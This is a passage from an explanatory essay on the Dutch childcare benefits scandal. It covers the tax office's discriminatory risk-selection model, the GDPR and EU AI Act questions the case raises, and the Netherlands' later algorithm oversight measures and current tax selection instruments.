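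The tax office switched FSV off on 27 February 2020. The data protection authority later fined the office €3.7 million, separately from the €2.75 million fine over nationality data. The office had no legal basis for FSV, had kept data in it for too long and had not properly secured access to it.

### Harsh law, institutional bias or the algorithm

Bouwmeester's explanation focuses on parliament and the courts. Parliament passed the benefits act without a hardship clause, although the Council of State, which also advises on legislation, had warned that such a clause was crucial to prevent serious injustice. After the Bulgarian fraud, both chambers unanimously passed stricter measures within six months. The courts then endorsed the strict reading for years.

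The harshness came only partly from the text of the law, however. The Council of State changed its position in 2019 without any change in the act, and the Tweede Kamer inquiry concluded from this that the law had always allowed a milder reading, which officials and judges had chosen not to use.

There is also good evidence of bias that did not depend on machine learning. A memo of July 2010, almost three years before the model, gave an example of a points system for selecting claims. Applicants got 10 points for a foreign nationality, or 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one, and lost 50 for having assets. The inquiry did not establish that officials used the system in this form, but the example shows what staff at the tax office considered a reasonable sign of risk. The cabinet and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights both later concluded that there had been institutional racism at the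 tax office.

Critics often overstate the case against the model. According to the official records, it selected applications but did not decide them, and its indicator distinguished Dutch from non-Dutch applicants. Bouwmeester, however, calls it a "decision-making algorithm" that treated a second nationality as a sign of fraud. The inquiry committee described the model more accurately, but it also concluded that the model had been ineffective because nobody had tested the indicators. The lack of testing was a serious failing, but it meant only that nobody knew whether the indicators worked. The committee also found that the model had reinforced its own selections, though it conceded that it could not reconstruct how the model had worked because the results of the monthly runs were missing.

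The model selected more than 80,000 people, and by January 2024 the government had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. The total number of compensated parents has since reached 44,000. The 5,500 and 44,000 figures are from different dates, but the gap between them is wide enough to show that most victims had never been selected by the model.

These explanations fit together quite well because each concerns a different stage. The model and the prejudices of the people who chose its indicators influenced who was checked. The reviewers' habits affected whether a check ended in a correction, and the all-or-nothing rule determined how much that correction cost. In the invented example, a proportional rule would have reduced the loss from €10,000 to €167 with the same model and the same official, but it would not have changed who was selected. The all-or-nothing rule therefore best explains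 how badly parents were hurt, and bias in selection helps explain which parents were hurt.

### Whether a score can be a decision

The ministry's defence that an official always decided became harder to rely on after 7 December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people's creditworthiness and argued that the lenders who received the scores made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people would have no effective protection at the stage that really determined the outcome.

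A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a person signs the final decision. But the ruling does not settle the Dutch case, where the score led to a check, which then led to a decision.

The score was less closely linked to the final decision than in the SCHUFA case. The German court that referred that case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Dutch reviewers did not see the score, examined evidence of their own, and left about 30 per cent of the selected childcare applications unchanged.

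The link between the score and the check is much stronger, since officials checked as many of the highest-ranked applications as they had time for. Article 22, however, covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the court did not say whether selection for a check qualifies. A letter asking for payslips probably would not. But the tax office also held back a new benefit or an increase until the check was finished, and for a low-income parent with a childcare bill, that delay is arguably significant enough.

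The GDPR has applied only since May 2018, so it covers just the model's last year and a half of use, but an older EU directive contained a similar rule.

A clear ruling that the score was a decision might have helped these parents less than one would expect. One of Article 22's main safeguards against automated decisions is the right to have a person look at the case, and an official had already looked at theirs.

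## How the case entered debates on the algorithm register and the EU AI Act

Many people outside the Netherlands came to know the scandal as a case of a discriminatory algorithm. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines*, published in October 2021, did much to establish that reading. It drew on the data protection authority's investigation, parliamentary papers and correspondence with the Dutch government.

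Amnesty mainly objected to the nationality indicator, which gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher score. It argued that by using it, the tax office had assumed that people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud, and that this was differential treatment based on ethnicity and therefore racial profiling. It added that officials could not see the reasons for a score, that parents could not defend themselves against it, and that supervision was fragmented and lacked binding powers.

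Amnesty demanded compensation for the discrimination itself and a ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them in risk scoring for law enforcement. It also wanted to keep self-learning algorithms out of public decisions that affect people's rights, and black-box systems out of areas such as benefit fraud. It asked for a public register, binding human rights assessments and independent supervision for the remaining algorithms. It said everyone affected should get a meaningful explanation, even if an official had taken part in the decision.

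The demand about proxies turned out to be relevant six months later, when the finance ministry disclosed that the model had also used how long ago a person's citizen service number was issued.

### Where the retellings go too far

Amnesty described the model as "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. But it also wrote that parents the model selected had their benefits suspended, and that the model could change how it worked "independently and autonomously". Amnesty wrote this before the ministry had released most of the documents. According to later evidence, the tax office held back only new benefits and increases during a check, and staff retrained the model themselves.

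Heikkilä's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) gave Politico's readers a version with fewer reservations. The article cited Trouw for the model's criteria and linked to the newspaper's story on low incomes, so Kleinnijenhuis's reporting had reached a European audience, though without his name. It opened with Chermaine Leysner, a mother of three who received a demand for more than €100,000 in 2012. The model cannot have selected her for that demand because, as the article notes, the tax office did not launch the model until 2013.

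Heikkilä also described dual nationality as a big risk indicator, although the model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. The article's summary attributed thousands of ruined lives to the use of an algorithm, but most of the recognised victims had never been selected by the model.

The politicians in the article drew different lessons from the case. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's top digital official, said it was exactly what every government should be scared of, but she still wanted public services to use more AI and argued that the AI Act would create the trust needed for that. Renske Leijten objected that the draft act protected people more against companies than against governments. She wanted the act to bind the users of high-risk systems too, because the state had been the user in the Dutch case.

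Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who was negotiating the Act in the European Parliament, wanted users of AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights and publish the results. She also wanted to ban fraud prediction based on profiling. Alexandra van Huffelen, by then the minister for digital affairs, spoke mainly about a new Dutch supervisor and wanted a person to look at every government decision based on AI, although a person had already looked at the cases of the parents selected by the model. Pieter Omtzigt blamed a lack of checks and balances and doubted that the Netherlands had done enough to prevent another failure, but he made no proposal for the Act.

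### The Dutch register, supervisor and audit

The government launched the algorithm register in early 2022, partly in response to a motion by the MP Jesse Klaver. The motion was part of parliament's handling of the benefits inquiry and predated Amnesty's report, so the scandal's influence on the register is well documented.

An entry in the algorithm register names the responsible government body and describes the algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data and workings, the role of staff, and any impact assessments. The register grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September. The government then decided not to make registration a legal requirement, because it expected legislation to slow the work and require costly supervision. It chose what it called mandatory self-regulation instead. In October 2026, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes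 blinde vlek* (2026) still described the registrations as incomplete.

An exception also lets government bodies withhold an algorithm, or leave out some of its indicators, if fraudsters could use the information to avoid being selected for a check. This would hardly justify hiding a nationality indicator, since people cannot easily change their nationality to lower a score. It might justify hiding other indicators, and outsiders would then have to trust the body's judgement.

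The new supervisor started in January 2023 as a department of the data protection authority. It identifies risks and coordinates the work of other supervisors, but it has no separate power to issue fines, so it falls short of the binding oversight that Amnesty wanted. The authority as a whole can enforce privacy law. The authority's budget for 2027 is €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026).

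For its 2022 report *Algoritmes getoetst*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) tested nine algorithms on governance, data, privacy, IT management and ethics. Three passed. Among the other six, the auditors found poor agreements with outside suppliers, weak control over who could access data, and a failure to check for bias.

The nine algorithms included the system that handles housing benefit applications, but not the risk classification model, because the auditors tested only algorithms in use. They also picked algorithms with a large impact and a high chance of problems, so the share that passed does not represent all government algorithms. Four of the nine made some decisions automatically, and all four were technically simple. The Algemene Rekenkamer stressed that simple algorithms can affect people just as much as complex ones.

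### Whether the AI Act would cover the model

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The definition excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

The tax office's model learned its weights and thresholds from examples, so it seems to qualify as AI under the EU AI Act. But it used logistic regression, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 place some uses of that method outside the Act's definition. The tax office could therefore have argued that its model was not AI, although the guidelines are not binding and a court might well disagree with them.

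Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk areas. One covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The tax office's model estimated whether an application was incorrect. This is close to evaluating eligibility, even though the tax office could have objected that the model only chose applications for checking.

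Article 6 exempts some systems in these areas, for example if they only prepare for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, even if it only selects cases for human assessment. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, for instance to predict their behaviour. Scoring people on their income, debts and family circumstances is profiling. The model would therefore have been high-risk if it counted as AI and fell within the benefits area.

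The tax office would have had the duties of both a provider and a user, because it had the model developed and used it under its own name. The main ones compare with its actual conduct as follows:

| Duty under the AI Act | What happened with the model |
|---|---|
| Examine the training data for bias (Article 10) | Nobody established beforehand whether the indicators had anything to do with causing errors |
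| Assign oversight to trained people who can understand and disregard the output (Articles 14 and 26) | Reviewers knew the scores were high, but not why |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | Staff built and tested the model over a long weekend, then put it straight into use |
| Register the system and its use in a public EU database (Article 49) | Parliament received the list of childcare indicators more than a year after the model's shutdown |
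| Inform the people on whom the system is used (Article 26) | Reviewers could not tell parents why the model had selected them |

The impact assessment would probably have made the most difference. Under Article 27, the tax office would have had to name the groups likely to be affected, the harm they might suffer and how it planned to deal with that harm. A yes-or-no question about Dutch nationality would have been hard to overlook in such a document. The record-keeping rules would have helped less, because a user has to keep a system's logs for only six months. The Act would therefore not necessarily have saved the 2014 indicator values that the tax office later could not retrieve.

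Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision, but only if the authority based the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects them. The ministry would presumably have answered that officials based their decisions to stop benefits on the parents' documents. A parent would then have had to argue, as under Article 22 of the GDPR, that the selection was itself such a decision.

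### What applies now and how far the case influenced the Act

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It would probably not have stopped the tax office, whose model predicted incorrect applications, most of which were not crimes. The ban on social scoring might have applied instead, because it covers some scores that lead to disproportionate treatment. But parents would have had to show that the score caused the harsh treatment, much of which came from the all-or-nothing rule.

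The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the impact assessment. Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt* that it becomes mandatory in December 2027 and that the data protection authority was urging organisations to prepare. The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless they significantly change the design earlier. A model like the tax office's could therefore run for years before the full requirements applied to it.

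The final Act includes much of what Leijten asked for, since it binds users as well as suppliers. It also includes the impact assessment Van Sparrentak asked for, though public bodies have to publish only a summary of the findings. It does not include her proposed ban on fraud prediction.

This match does not prove that the Dutch case changed the text. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already listed public benefits as a high-risk area, six months before Amnesty's report. The European Parliament added the impact assessment later, and a negotiator who used the Dutch case had pushed for it, so some influence is plausible. But Heikkilä documents only that politicians cited the scandal while debating the Act, and the Act does not mention it.

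### The tax office's current algorithms

The tax office still selects cases automatically, although the benefits service is now a separate organisation within the finance ministry. In August 2025 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote to the state secretary about more than 100 "selection instruments" used to choose which tax returns, applications and requests to review manually. In the letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the authority expressed "serious concerns" about whether the tax office could justify its criteria.

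The figures are in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025). For 40 per cent of the instruments, staff had chosen the criteria from general experience, as they had the indicators for the childcare model. For almost 15 per cent, nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. More than 20 per cent used protected characteristics such as age, marital status or nationality, some of which can be relevant to tax. The tax office had carried out a data protection assessment for fewer than 10 per cent and a human rights assessment for none. The oldest instrument dated from the mid-1990s.

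The investigative site Follow the Money put this more strongly. In *Meer dan 50 algoritmes van de Belastingdienst zijn illegaal*, Strop and Davidson (2025) wrote that the authority considered more than 50 of the algorithms illegal. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom agreed in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that the method was unlawful, while the tax office called that conclusion exaggerated.

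The authority wrote that selection without an objective justification is discriminatory and unlawful, and that experience alone does not demonstrate such a justification. It did not declare the algorithms illegal. The headline treats a missing justification as proof that none exists. Still, the tax office's defence is weak, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. The missing records are therefore a legal problem even if every criterion turns out to be defensible.

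The tax office sent the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens a plan for testing all the instruments. In its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the authority called the plan a "solid basis" but warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement. According to *Stand-van-zakenbrief Bijlage 1* (2026), an update for a parliamentary debate that September, the tax office aimed to test 40 instruments in 2026 and the rest by the end of 2027, but the schedule was under pressure.

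None of the tests completed by then had led to a change. That could mean the instruments were sound, or that the tests were too lenient. The authority itself is checking all the tests from 2026, which should help settle the question.

### Whether risk selection needs its own law

Article 22 of the GDPR bans fully automated decisions, with exceptions that include decisions permitted by law. When the GDPR came into force, the Dutch legislature assumed that risk selection did not always involve such a decision. Later doubts about that assumption arose partly from the benefits scandal and partly from the SCHUFA case, according to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 the state's lawyer advised that automated risk selection probably could count as an automated decision.

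The data protection authority took a milder view that October. It held that risk selection needs no specific law if the organisation meets five conditions:

- It has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
- It regularly checks whether discrimination is occurring anyway.
- Significant consequences follow only after a person has meaningfully reviewed the case.
- Selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
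- People can find out enough about the selection.

The childcare model would probably have failed the third condition, because the delay to new benefits and increases began before any review. It would also have failed the first. By this standard, it would have needed a specific law.

In August 2025 the authority asked the tax office to consider whether it needed such a law after all, at least for some instruments. The state secretary replied in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025) that a law was not the ultimate solution, because the tax office would still have to justify its criteria and prevent discrimination. That is true, but there is still a case for a law, because it would make parliament debate the use of risk selection in advance. In the childcare case, parliament learned about the indicators years afterwards.

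Drouen and colleagues found similar gaps when they held group interviews with eleven other public bodies. These bodies had generally not addressed the risk of discrimination explicitly when developing their instruments. Many believed that selecting a case had no effect on how staff then handled it, but the researchers did not test this.

### Selecting by data or banning it

The main argument for data-driven selection is that governments cannot check everyone. Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits service, deals with about 6 million households. It reports in its information plan for 2026–2028 that it handles more than 90 per cent of over 50 million yearly transactions without human intervention. Good selection can also spare people unnecessary checks. In an invented example, 5 per cent of claims contain an error, so a thousand random checks find 50 errors and bother 950 people whose claims were correct,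 or 19 for every error. If selection doubles the share of checked claims that contain errors to 10 per cent, the checks bother 9 such people for every error.

The Algemene Rekenkamer adds that an algorithm can in principle be more transparent than an official, because its instructions are fixed and can be inspected. The data protection authority also accepts that the tax office needs risk selection.

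Van Sparrentak argues for a ban because such systems have produced only very bad outcomes and because partial data about a person cannot determine what that person will do. The second point is right about individuals, but a selection tool only needs to find groups in which errors are more common. A stronger objection is that selection can place the burden of checks on the same groups again and again, including the many members who made no mistake, while random checks spread it across everyone. In the childcare case, the burden fell on people on low incomes, who were also the least able to wait for a delayed benefit.

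The case for selection also depends on evidence that it finds more errors than random checks would, and the tax office never properly collected that evidence for its model. The benefits service, Dienst Toeslagen, now intends to collect it. Its *Visie op algoritmische systemen* makes random samples the basis of checks and allows targeted checks only for a demonstrated problem, with statistically validated criteria and a random sample alongside them. A person must be involved in every individual decision that follows, and staff may not use self-learning algorithms to choose whom to check.

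These rules address several of the old model's failings and seem better than a complete ban. Oddly, because people write all the selection rules, the targeted checks probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI, and so outside its duties on impact assessments and explanations. The same would have been true of the old "high benefit, high risk" rule, which mostly caught people on low incomes without any machine learning.
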